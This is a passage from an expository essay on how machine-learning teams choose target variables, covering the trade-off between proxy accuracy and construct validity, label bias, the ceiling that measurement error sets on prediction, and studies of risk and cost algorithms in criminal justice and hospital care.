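A negative difference meant that a student had done worse than expected. While teaching a first-year class, the data scientist noticed that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. The predictions also matched who stayed in college and graduated. The copying is better evidence that the predictions reflect work ethic, because the difference also includes the effects of everything else that lowers grades, such as illness or an evening job, and these could also make a student drop out.

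*Bridging* means training on an outcome that is easy to collect and checking it against a better one that is scarce. The mathematics tutor's data scientist wanted to know whether rewritten lessons had helped weak readers, but had reading scores from only a few schools. A neural network learned to predict those scores from pupils' behaviour in an early lesson. The data scientist used the predictions for other pupils after they proved reasonably close to the known scores. Of the five methods, bridging comes closest to what validity theorists ask for, though it assumes that the schools with scores resemble the rest.

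*Refining* means making small corrections to a definition. Veterinary records had no mature system of disease codes, so a data scientist and a vet read clinical notes, looked for animals their current rule had misclassified, and changed the rule. They did this 20 to 30 times and accepted that about 10 per cent of the labels would still be wrong.

### A firm limit for accuracy and a flexible one for validity

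*Swapping* means replacing the outcome with a different one, as CarCorp did when it moved to credit scores. One researcher who wanted to predict the complications of diabetes started with cardiovascular disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the biological measurements in the dataset. Both outcomes concern complications of diabetes, but the features included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so the model may have been partly predicting a quantity from itself. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about it if the model were to be used in a clinic.

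Several of the data scientists had firm cut-offs for performance. One would go ahead with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7. They were much more flexible about validity, depending on the stakes and on whether they could compensate for weak validity elsewhere, for example by changing what users saw on the screen. Guerdan and Saxena think this is because performance, unlike validity, can be summarized in a single number.

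Considering the stakes is sensible, but if the accuracy requirement is fixed and the validity requirement can change, repeated revisions will tend to reduce validity. Developers will replace a target that misses the accuracy cut-off but may keep one that has drifted from the construct. Guerdan and Saxena call the gradual lowering of a requirement *standard erosion*, and they found signs of it in several projects. The cut-off is also hard to defend as a general rule, because the neural network for pneumonia would have passed it easily and its developers still thought it too dangerous to use.

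One team did notice a validity problem but could not fix it, and both outcomes depended on what one data scientist happened to know. The team had built a model to find patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, and it predicted test results accurately. Then the data scientist realised that the patients with test results had already looked ill to a doctor, whereas the clinic wanted to use the model on everybody. The held-out score could not reveal the problem, because doctors had selected the held-out patients in the same way. The team found no remedy and abandoned the project. The data scientist later came across case-control methods, which biostatisticians had developed for this kind of data and which might have saved the project.

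The study cannot show how often standards erode, because its fifteen participants were recruited through the researchers' professional networks and described their own work. Their explanations for their choices also relied on memory, which can be unreliable. An experiment can test more directly whether people drift towards predictable targets.

### An experiment on choosing targets

Guo and colleagues recruited 48 students from scientific and technical subjects who had all completed at least one course or tutorial in machine learning. Each student did two tasks in the role of a data scientist at a university during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one, they chose a target for a model that would find students with mental health problems, so the university could offer them therapy. In the other, the model would find students whose academic performance had dropped, so the university could offer them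 tutoring.

Each task came with ten yes-or-no outcomes from a survey. For mental health, these ranged from often worrying about one's mental health to often washing one's hands. Participants could choose a single outcome or join two with "or", which made 10 + 45 = 55 candidate targets.

The software measured performance by *sensitivity*, the share of students with the outcome whom a logistic regression correctly identified in held-out data. To estimate relevance, a language model turned the description of the target and the description of the construct into lists of numbers, or vectors, d and c. The relevance score was the cosine of the angle between them:

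relevance = (d · c) / (‖d‖ ‖c‖)

The score is close to 1 when the model treats the two descriptions as similar in meaning. Participants saw these figures through a different one of four interfaces for each task.

| Interface | Order of the suggested targets | Scores on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No suggestions | Performance |
| Relevance-first | Most relevant at the top | Relevance, with performance after a click |
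| Performance-first | Most predictable at the top | Performance |
| Pareto-front | Best combinations of the two at the top | Both |

Twenty-four students used each interface. The researchers told them that both relevance and sensitivity mattered, let them decide how to weight the two, and asked them to use their own judgement of relevance.

The results below are in Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

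| Comparison | Relevance of the chosen target | Sensitivity of the resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-front against baseline | 1.16 higher | 0.84 lower |
| Pareto-front against performance-first | 1.34 higher | 1.13 lower |
| Relevance-first against baseline | 1.14 higher | Lower (no g given) |
| Relevance-first against performance-first | 1.33 higher | 0.84 lower |

The baseline group, which received no recommendations, ended up with much the same kind of target as the performance-first group, which the software steered towards predictable targets. The difference between the two groups was not significant.

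Guo and colleagues also traced which targets participants looked at as they worked. Participants using the baseline interface typically started with highly relevant targets and gradually moved to more predictable ones. Those using the relevance-first interface also moved towards more predictable targets but stopped sooner. Those using the performance-first interface moved towards relevance but stayed among the targets with high sensitivity. One of them changed a choice after noticing that other targets scored higher, then on reflection found "a reason that this could be relevant".

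Participants did not seem to notice the effect. Whichever interface they used, they described their final choice as moderately relevant, and on average they said they had given validity and performance similar weight. A team's belief that it has balanced the two is therefore poor evidence that it has done so.

Guo and colleagues call this tendency "performance bias". Their smaller 2025 study, with 20 participants, had also found that putting performance first led to quicker decisions but less suitable targets. The tendency may not be specific to machine learning. *Does counting change what counts?* (2024) covers 21 experiments, with about 23,000 participants, on managerial, policy and consumer choices in which only some attributes were given as numbers. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision-making*, participants consistently gave more weight to the numbers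 than to star ratings, bar charts and verbal descriptions.

### How much the experiment shows

Baseline participants saw a new sensitivity score after every attempt but no information about relevance. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they can see one of the two scores, but not what they would do if they saw neither. The result is still useful because most modelling software also reports accuracy but not validity.

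The researchers also built the conflict between relevance and predictive performance into the tasks. For mental health, they picked a set of outcomes in which the more relevant ones were harder to predict. For academic performance, they reused the same data under different names and gave the most relevant name to the least predictable column. This made the two tasks comparable, but the experiment therefore does not measure how often relevance and performance conflict in real data.

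A more serious problem is that two of the interfaces displayed the relevance score that Guo and colleagues later used to grade participants' choices. People who can see a score will tend to choose targets that do well on it, whether or not those targets are more relevant. Guo and colleagues did check the language model's relevance judgements against those of participants, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for mental health and 0.53 for academic performance, which is moderate. Four other students agreed with one another at 0.45 and 0.49, so the model agreed with participants about as well as these students agreed with one another.

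To deal with this, the researchers calculated relevance again from participants' own comparisons of pairs of targets. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each target i a score βᵢ such that

P(people judge i more relevant than j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

The pattern was the same but weaker. The Pareto-front interface's advantage fell from 1.34 to 0.84 over performance-first and from 1.16 to 0.75 over the baseline. The advantage over the baseline narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). These are probably the fairer estimates. They still give good evidence that recommending predictable targets does harm, and somewhat weaker evidence that people drift even without such recommendations.

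Sensitivity is also an odd measure of how predictable a target is, because a model that flags every student has a sensitivity of 1. Models often flag more people when an outcome is more common, and joining two outcomes with "or" makes the combined outcome more common than either one alone. Some of the performance that participants pursued may therefore have had little to do with accurate prediction.

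Finally, the participants were students. Guo and colleagues accept that experts may be harder to sway because they know the subject better. But the researcher who changed the target variable from heart disease to kidney function was a working professional, and professionals also have managers who ask about accuracy.

### The Pareto front as a selection rule

One target *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both validity and performance and better on at least one of them. The *Pareto front* is the set of targets that no other target dominates. Finding it doesn't require deciding how much validity is worth relative to performance. The table gives an invented example for the hospital. Validity is each target's correlation with the nurses' scores for need, and performance is the share of variance that a model explains among held-out patients.

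| Target | Validity | Performance | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illnesses weighted by severity | 0.65 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Number of chronic conditions | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Emergency visits | 0.45 | 0.20 | No |
| Total cost | 0.35 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Parking fees | 0.05 | 0.70 | Yes |

The hospital can drop emergency visits as a target, because the number of chronic conditions is both more valid and easier to predict. No sensible weighting of the two standards would favour emergency visits. But parking fees stay on the Pareto front, because the most predictable target always does, however irrelevant, unless an equally predictable one is more valid.

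Guo and colleagues' interface gave five stars to the targets on the front, four stars to those on the front of the remaining targets, and so on. Participants saw what they would lose in relevance by choosing a more predictable target, and they had less need to search. They examined 8.5 different targets on average, compared with 14.8 for the baseline, and took 286 seconds, compared with 402, although the time difference could be due to chance. Eighteen of the 24 people who used this interface preferred it to the other one they tried.

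It is less clear that the front itself reduced the drift. Within each group of stars, the software listed the most relevant targets first. The most relevant target is always on the front, ties aside, so it topped this list as well as the relevance-first list. The two interfaces also did about equally well on relevance. The reduction more likely came from the relevance score that both displayed, which participants could weigh against the sensitivity figure.

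### What a principled balance needs

A team still has to choose among the targets on the Pareto front. If it chooses by intuition, its choices are likely to drift, so it needs a rule that it can state and defend.

It could set an exchange rate between the two standards, by giving validity a weight w and adding up:

score = w · validity + (1 − w) · performance

In the invented example, the number of chronic conditions scores highest if w is between about 0.35 and 0.75. The severity index scores highest at higher weights, and parking fees at lower ones. Total cost never scores highest, even though it is on the front. An advantage of the rule is that anyone can see and criticise the weight. However, it lets enough accuracy make up for almost complete irrelevance, and a hospital gains nothing by predicting parking fees well. Multiplying the two numbers would avoid that result, but the choice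 of formula would be just as arbitrary. The best way to justify a weight would be to work out how many sick patients miss a place under each target, but a team that could do this would have adopted the consequences-first view.

A minimum level of validity is easier to defend. If the hospital requires a correlation of at least 0.5 with the nurses' scores, only the severity index and the number of chronic conditions remain, and the hospital can choose the more predictable of the two. Guerdan and Saxena suggest that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they start. They prefer this to making a team fix its target before training any model, because that would rule out the trial and error that led to some of the best ideas in their interviews. A team can still require more validity when the stakes are higher, as many data scientists already do. But it should set the minimum before it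 sees the accuracy figures, because afterwards it will be tempted to set it just below the validity of its favourite target.

A minimum validity requirement is only as reliable as the evidence used to check it. Requiring a high score from Guo and colleagues' language model would test whether a target's name sounds like the concept it is meant to measure. Total cost might pass such a test, since "medical spending" and "health need" are similar phrases.

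A stricter rule puts validity first and uses performance only to break ties. Taken literally, it would require the hospital to choose the severity index over the number of chronic conditions, gaining 0.05 in validity but losing more than a third of the variance its model could explain. That seems a bad trade-off, especially as the team could not reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.65 from one of 0.60 with 300 interviews. The rule is much more sensible if the team treats two targets as tied whenever it lacks the evidence to tell which is more valid. It can then choose the one with better performance, provided that the extra accuracy comes from predicting need rather than the flaws in the proxy.

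The most defensible way to balance the two criteria is probably for the team to set a minimum for validity in advance, set a minimum for performance below which predictions are no use, and use performance to choose among targets of similar validity. Practitioners would lose some of the flexibility they value, but only the freedom to lower these minimums without saying so. They could still invent new targets.

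It would also make them question whether they have to accept the data they already have. The mathematics tutor's data scientist said that a team with a "magical oracle" would have collected test results for everybody, so the team used a substitute only because it lacked those results. If no target in the file reaches the minimum, the team can weigh the expense of getting better data against what it would lose by giving up. CarCorp, for instance, could have offered a discount to dealers who reported which customers they financed.

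## Whether accuracy on a proxy carries over to the construct

Performance can sensibly break ties between targets only if a model that predicts the proxy well also tends to predict the construct well. Random error does little to weaken this relationship, but contamination that the features can predict may destroy it, as the army's two criteria showed. A model can even get better at predicting the proxy while getting worse at predicting the construct.

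### The ceiling that random error sets

Suppose first that noise is the proxy's only fault. A patient's cost is again Y = T + E, a stable part plus chance, and P = f(X) is the model's prediction. If E is unrelated to the features, P can vary with Y only through T, so

Corr(P, Y) = Cov(P, T) / (SD(P) · SD(Y)) = Corr(P, T) · SD(T) / SD(Y)

The last fraction is the square root of the reliability, which is Var(T) / Var(Y). Corr(P, T) cannot exceed 1, so the correlation between a model's predictions and the target cannot exceed √reliability. This limit is 0.77 when the reliability is 0.6, and 0.5 when it is 0.25. It does not depend on the algorithm or on how many patients the hospital has on file.

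Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct a correlation for measurement error. *Procedures in employment psychology* applies the correction to hiring tests. Because both the test scores and the criterion contain noise, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a test has a reliability of 0.8 and the criterion, foremen's ratings, has a reliability of 0.5, the limit is √0.4, or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.4 is then 63 per cent of the maximum these measures allow.

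Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, tested how much random error in a target measure lowers prediction accuracy. Neuroscientists try to predict people's abilities and symptoms from brain scans, often using how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together, but the predictions are usually poor. Gell and colleagues took three measures that contain little noise, added random error to them in increasing amounts, and trained new models each time. With the original scores of about 550 people, the models explained 23 per cent of the variance in overall cognitive ability, 22 per cent in "crystallised" cognition and 19 per cent in grip strength. When the added error lowered the reliability from about 0.9 to about 0.6, the new models explained 12, 10 and 10 per cent.

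The ceiling alone would have reduced these figures by a third, but they fell by about half, probably because noisy labels also make it harder to learn a pattern from 550 people. In another test, with age as the target, a model trained on 652 people with a target reliability of 0.81 did about as well as one trained on the full sample of several thousand with a target reliability of 0.49. A team with a noisy target may therefore gain more by improving its measurements than by recruiting more people.

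Gell and colleagues found the same relationship among measures without added noise. Across 36 psychological and physical measures in one group of young adults, reliability correlated with R² at 0.62, and every measure with a reliability below 0.6 had an R² below 0.02. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with added noise, because the most reliable measures included vocabulary and combined cognitive scores, which may also be more closely linked to brain activity.

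A low held-out score can mean that the features contain little information about the attribute or that the target is noisy. A team can distinguish between these by measuring some people twice to estimate the target's reliability, then dividing R² by that reliability, as Foster and colleagues did for job ratings. Suppose one target has an R² of 0.20 and a reliability of 0.4, and another has an R² of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.9. The model explains half of the stable variance in the first target but only a third in the second, so the raw scores rank them in the wrong order.

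If a model scores above the ceiling, its features must share some of the variation that was counted as error in the retest. An example would be predictions that correlate at 0.8 with a mood questionnaire whose retest reliability is 0.5. Perhaps people answered the questionnaire and supplied the features on the same bad day.

### Why two high correlations do not guarantee a third

Even a model that reached the ceiling would only predict T, which may differ from the construct. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.8 with the proxy, and the proxy correlates at 0.7 with the construct. The correlation between the predictions and the construct could then be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.99.

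To see why, put all three variables on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the correlation between prediction and proxy, and b the correlation between proxy and construct. Then split the prediction and the construct into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

P = a·Y + √(1 − a²)·H

Y* = b·Y + √(1 − b²)·K

Multiplying the two lines and taking the average gives

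Corr(P, Y*) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · Corr(H, K)

Corr(H, K) can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between model and construct must lie between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). Here ab is 0.56 and the square root is 0.43, so the range is 0.13 to 0.99. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this proof and shows that both extremes are possible. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out how high two correlations must be to guarantee a given third one, which is useful when combining results from separate studies.

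H is the part of the prediction that does not follow the proxy, and K is the part of the construct that the proxy misses. Suppose the hospital's bills understate the need of rural patients. If the model tends to overpredict these patients' costs, H and K are positively correlated, and the model is a better guide to need than its score suggests. If the model tends to underpredict their costs, it understates their need even more than the bills do. The held-out score cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on a.

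The model is certain to correlate positively with the construct only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If the two correlations are equal, each must be above 0.71. In the invented hospital example, the model explained half the variance in cost, so a is 0.71, and cost correlated with the nurses' scores at 0.35, which is b. That makes a² + b² about 0.62, so the model's correlation with the nurses' scores could be anywhere from −0.41 to 0.91.

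Two variables can be negatively correlated even when each is positively correlated with a third. Good Morning America describes an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001, using New York Yankees batting records. Players with more hits overall tended to have more triples and more home runs, yet triples and home runs were negatively correlated. This is probably because fast runners hit triples and strong men hit home runs, while both get plenty of hits.

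If a is the model's correlation with the proxy and b is the proxy's correlation with the construct, ab is a reasonable guess for the model's correlation with the construct when nothing else is known. *When is correlation transitive* proves that ab is the average correlation over all possible arrangements of the three variables given a and b, if every direction is equally likely. But a team usually knows something about how its proxy arose. If the proxy is the construct plus random error, the ceiling argument gives a = Corr(P, Y*) · b, so the model's correlation with the construct is a/b, which is higher than both a and ab because b is below 1.

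If a is 0.8 and b is 0.7, a/b is 1.14, which is impossible for a correlation, so the proxy's error cannot be purely random. A model that predicts the proxy better than the construct does must be predicting something else in the proxy. A team that has estimated b from a small sample can check this in a minute, but a contaminated proxy can still pass.

### Two targets and two features

The following example shows how far accuracy on a proxy can diverge from accuracy on the construct. Target A is the construct plus random noise of equal variance, so its reliability is 0.5. Target B is 0.5 times the construct plus 0.866 times an unrelated contaminant. The team has two independent features, x₁, which correlates at 0.6 with the construct, and x₂, which correlates at 0.9 with the contaminant. Each feature is unrelated to everything else, and every variable has a variance of 1 (A after rescaling).

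| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of target with construct | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Best model | 0.42·x₁ | 0.30·x₁ + 0.78·x₂ |
| Held-out R² | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of predictions with construct | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Each weight in a model is the feature's correlation with a component multiplied by that component's share of the target. For target B, the weights are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for x₁ and 0.9 × 0.866 = 0.78 for x₂. The squared weights sum to R² = 0.09 + 0.61 = 0.70. The covariance between the predictions and the construct comes only from x₁ and is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. Dividing it by the predictions' standard deviation, √0.70, gives a correlation of 0.22 between the predictions and the construct.

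Suppose a hospital used each model to pick the top tenth of its patients, and all the variables were normally distributed. The patients chosen by the model of A would average 1.05 standard deviations above the mean on the construct, and those chosen by the model of B only 0.38, even though the model of B would look almost four times as good on a leaderboard.

The team could improve the model of B by deleting x₂, its most predictive feature. The model's R² would fall from 0.70 to 0.09, but its predictions would correlate more strongly with the construct, at 0.60, the same as the predictions of A.

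### When an extra feature makes a model worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, proves a general result about such deletions. The title refers to the common advice to give a model every available feature, on the grounds that it will use the informative ones and ignore the rest. That advice is sound for predicting the proxy.

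Let f(X) be the best prediction of the proxy from some features X, and f(X, Z) the best prediction once the team adds Z. Let G be the amount by which adding Z reduces the mean squared error on the proxy:

G = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]

The theorem gives the change in the mean squared error on the *construct*:

E[(f(X, Z) − Y*)²] − E[(f(X) − Y*)²] = G − 2·E[Cov(f(X, Z), Y* | X)]

G is never negative, and it adds to the longer model's error on the construct. The covariance measures how much the longer model's predictions rise with the construct among people with the same X. Adding Z reduces the error on the construct only if this covariance, on average, is more than half of G. With a perfect proxy, the covariance equals G, so the error falls by G. In the example of target B, adding x₂ gave a G of 0.61 and no covariance with the construct, so the error on the construct rose by 0.61.

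A corollary applies to a single feature, Z, that enters the model linearly. If, among people with the same X, Z is positively related to the proxy but negatively related or unrelated to the construct, the team will predict the construct better by leaving Z out. The same is true with the signs reversed. If Z is related to both in the same direction, and the proxy and construct are on the same scale, then as a rule of thumb, including Z improves prediction of the construct only if Z covaries with the construct at least half as strongly as it does with the proxy.

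The paper's main example is predicting crime. Judges in the United States often consider a defendant's risk to the public when deciding on detention, and the models that estimate this risk learn from arrests. Arrests depend on both what people do and where the police are. The paper cites Beckett and colleagues, who found that the concentration of police in parts of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Cai and colleagues found that speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for actual speeding, measured from mobile phone movement.

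Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built an artificial world with past and future behaviour, past and future arrests, and the level of policing in each person's neighbourhood. Behaviour and policing each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future behaviour correlate at 0.4. If policing has no effect on behaviour, applying the paper's formulas shows that a model using only past arrests explains 5 per cent of the variance in future arrests, and that adding the policing level raises this to 16 per cent. But the correlation between the model's predictions and future behaviour falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

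Two people can have the same number of past arrests even though one lives in a heavily policed area and the other does not. The person in the heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences, since fewer offences there lead to the same number of arrests. That person is therefore less likely than the other to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model of arrests that includes neighbourhood correctly predicts the higher risk of arrest, but a judge who reads its output as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is more likely to offend.

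This can happen even when neighbourhood is relevant to crime. In the same artificial world, including neighbourhood would reduce the squared error on behaviour only if its effect on behaviour were stronger than about 0.38, nearly as strong as its direct effect on arrests.

### The theorem applied to real records

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The labels were real later arrests. Nobody had a record of actual reoffending, so the researchers simulated it, giving each person a probability of

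Pr(reoffends) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, Z is 1 in a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere, and ρ is the assumed link between district and crime among people of the same age and record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the probability is 43 per cent outside these districts. Inside them it is 31 per cent if ρ is −0.5 and 55 per cent if ρ is 0.5.

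The shorter model was better at identifying simulated reoffenders when ρ was negative, and the longer one was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The choice of features therefore depends on an assumption about crime, the value of ρ, that arrest records cannot test. A court cannot use this result alone to choose between the models, but a team can try a range of values for ρ and see whether its choice changes.

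The other case study had a better stand-in for the truth. It reused the data released on the hospital cost algorithm, which are synthetic patient records that preserve the statistical relationships in the real ones. Its two models both predicted the next year's medical costs. One used all 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics such as race, sex and age. The researchers then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the next year.

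At every programme size tested, the model with fewer features found more of these high-need patients. It also selected more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending very well, partly because it reflects a patient's access to care, and the smaller model could make less use of this information. The result is persuasive because both models had the same target, so a better label cannot explain the improvement. But a count of chronic diseases is itself a proxy that misses undiagnosed illness. The comparison also removed 22 features at once, so it does not show which of them made the larger model worse at finding high-need patients.

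Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, ran a test in which they knew exactly how the proxy differed from the truth. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, and created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by a random amount. In the most biased version, the amount averaged 2.5 points on a scale from 4 to 20.

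Some of their models used *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. Others used only a rubric of 396 items that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. A third group used both. The models with embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric-only models did, but predicted the original scores less accurately. A model could identify an applicant's gender almost perfectly from the embeddings. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, a model given a random man and a random woman could still tell which was which 81 per cent of the time.

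A rubric is a practical way to choose features because experts select them for their relevance to the construct, rather than for how well they predict the proxy. It does not remove every effect of biased labels. As Isley and colleagues point out, if women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, the model may learn to give public service too little weight. The bias they studied was also simple, a shift by gender, whereas real admissions officers may be unfair in ways that involve the rubric's own items.

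### Whether a residual is an error

The model's departures from the proxy have mostly been harmful in the cases so far, but H and K can also go together, and then the model departs from the proxy toward the construct. The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug made this point in 2022 about using machine learning to estimate poverty.

Governments need current figures on poverty, but in some developing regions household surveys are more than ten years apart. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate survey-based measures of poverty from satellite images and phone records. Mussgnug argued that this involves a "predictive reframing", in which developers set out to measure poverty but end up predicting one particular measure of it. In a well-known study from Rwanda, the target was an index built from eight phone survey questions about household size, the number of children, electricity, and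 ownership of things such as a radio, a refrigerator or a bicycle. Mussgnug found no attempt in the study to validate the index as a measure of poverty.

Mussgnug argued that a model could reproduce the index accurately, and the index could measure poverty well, yet the model could still give poor information about poverty, because the relationship is not transitive. The *residuals*, the differences between the labels and the predictions, might be small on average but fall mainly on the poorest districts. Neither the developers who check the model against the index nor the economists who check the index against poverty would look for this, since the developers don't study poverty and the economists don't study the model.

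A residual may also arise because the model's prediction is closer to the construct than the label is. Suppose the people of a prosperous fishing region spend their money on boats and good roofs, and few own bicycles or radios. The index will rate them as poor. A model that has learned from other regions that good roofs go with high scores may rate them as well off. Held-out testing would count the difference as the model's error, even though the survey-based index was wrong.

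Random error is a less speculative case. Target A in the worked example correlates with the construct at 0.71. If x₁ correlated with the construct at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the best model of A would explain only 32 per cent of A's variance, but its predictions would correlate with the construct at 0.8. The predictions would therefore measure the construct better than the labels used to train the model.

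Mussgnug proposed that developers treat such models as measuring instruments calibrated by an algorithm. People regard a watch set by an atomic clock as measuring time, not as predicting what the clock would show, and they judge it by whether it measures time. Similarly, developers would use a survey index to calibrate their model but would have to show that the model measures poverty. They would need to justify their choice of index, compare it with others, and find out how the residuals relate to poverty.

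This gives the responsibility to the people who know most about how the model behaves, which is sensible. But the comparison with watches is too favorable to the models, because watchmakers have excellent clocks to check against, while economists disagree about what a poverty index should contain. Nobody can tell from a residual alone whether the model or the survey is wrong, so the developers would need independent evidence, such as visits to the districts where the two disagree most.

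### When accuracy is a sound guide

According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, most research on wrong labels treats them as a statistical nuisance. If the errors are unrelated to the features, there is good reason to be relaxed about them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if Y = Y* + S, where S is independent of all the features, the kitchen-sink advice is right after all, and adding features never makes the best prediction of the construct worse. The proof is that

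E[Y | X, Z] = E[Y* | X, Z] + E[S]

so the best model of the proxy is the best model of the construct plus a constant. The constant does not affect the order in which the hospital ranks its patients. The same assumption also protects comparisons between models, because the noise raises every model's mean squared error by the same amount.

Yes-or-no labels cannot have exactly this kind of noise, because whenever a "yes" is wrong, the true answer is "no". But suppose the false alarm rate and the miss rate are the same for everybody and add up to less than 1. Then the formula that converted a group's share of high-cost patients into its share of high-need patients also converts each patient's predicted risk of high cost into a risk of high need. The second risk rises with the first, so a model that predicts the proxy correctly will still rank people correctly by their true risk.

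This reassurance does not apply to every individual. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* that a clinical prediction model can perform well across a population while exposing individual patients to a "lottery of mistakes". The hospital may know that a tenth of its labels are wrong without knowing which ones, so it cannot tell which patients the resulting model will fail. Equal error rates are also a strong assumption. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) notes that label errors in the social sciences and health care often vary with membership of a protected group, which makes predictions systematically wrong.

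Comparing different targets requires a further argument. In *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects*, Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026) set out a condition under which the measure with the higher R² is the better one. Their measures are predictors of an outcome, not targets. For example, they examined how working hours relate to job satisfaction in a Chinese survey, and whether a language model's estimate of a person's hours could replace the survey answer.

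Let M be any measure of the construct Y*, let O be the outcome, and let Ô be the best linear prediction of O from whatever stands in the brackets. Leaving out control variables, which their version includes, the condition is

Cov(M, O − Ô(Y*)) = 0

In words, once the construct has explained all it can of the outcome, the measure is unrelated to what remains. It then follows that

R²(O | M) = R²(O | Y*) · Corr(M, Y*)²

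R²(O | Y*) is the same for every measure, so a measure with a higher R² must be more closely related to the construct. Suppose the hospital's outcome is days in hospital next year, and need explains 30 per cent of its variance. If the condition holds, a measure that correlates at 0.60 with need will explain 11 per cent, and one that correlates at 0.35 will explain 4 per cent. The hospital could therefore rank the measures by their correlation with need without observing need itself.

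The condition can easily fail. Patients with good access to care may stay out of hospital because a doctor treats them early. Cost also reflects access, so it would then be related to days in hospital for reasons other than need. A language model that estimates someone's working hours partly from their income could have the same problem, since income may affect job satisfaction directly. Y* is unobserved, so nobody can check the condition directly. In addition to using R², Jiang and colleagues check whether their measures lead to the same substantive conclusions as the survey answers.

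A similar result holds for targets, with the roles reversed. Put proxy and construct on the same standard scale and write Y = b·Y* + e, where b is their correlation. If the features contain no information about e, then

R²(Y | X) = b² · R²(Y* | X)

and, for a given set of features, the most predictable target is also the most valid one. This is the strongest vindication that choosing by performance can hope for. Target A satisfies the condition, since 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. For target B the formula would give 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, and the other 0.61 of its R² comes from the contaminant.

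| What separates proxy from construct | Does a better model of the proxy predict the construct better? | Is the more predictable target the more valid one? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Yes, on average | Yes |
| Contamination that the features cannot predict | Yes, on average | Yes |
| Contamination that the features can predict | Not reliably | Not reliably: contamination can raise the score |
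| A missing part of the construct | Reliably only for the part the proxy covers | Not reliably: a narrow target may be easier to predict |

A team therefore has to ask whether any of its features could affect the proxy without going through the construct. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose criteria for judging this kind of bias from a causal diagram. Even a rough diagram would help the hospital. Distance from the clinic, type of insurance and last year's bills can all affect this year's bills in obvious ways that don't involve illness. Such a route is less obvious for blood test results, although these are missing for patients who never see a doctor.

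A small sample of better labels is more convincing than a diagram. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a group too small to train on and using it to compare sets of features. The hospital could compare targets the same way, by checking each model's predictions against scores from 300 nurse interviews. If the nurses' scores had a reliability of 0.85 and their errors were random, the predictions of target A would correlate with the scores at about 0.55 and the predictions of target B at about 0.20, a difference large enough to detect easily with 300 interviews. But the comparison could favour the wrong model if the nurses' scores shared the proxy's flaws.

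## What changed when different targets were trained on the same data

Some teams have trained models on the same real records and changed only the target. Others have checked a target already in use against data that other people recorded separately. Most of these studies concern medicine or crime, and most compare racial groups.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The best-known comparison involves hospital care programmes that choose patients by predicted cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the data behind the scores and the patients' later health records. Outsiders rarely get all three. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

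The algorithm predicted next year's costs from one year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was *calibrated* as a forecast of cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same average costs. An auditor who checked the algorithm only against cost would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

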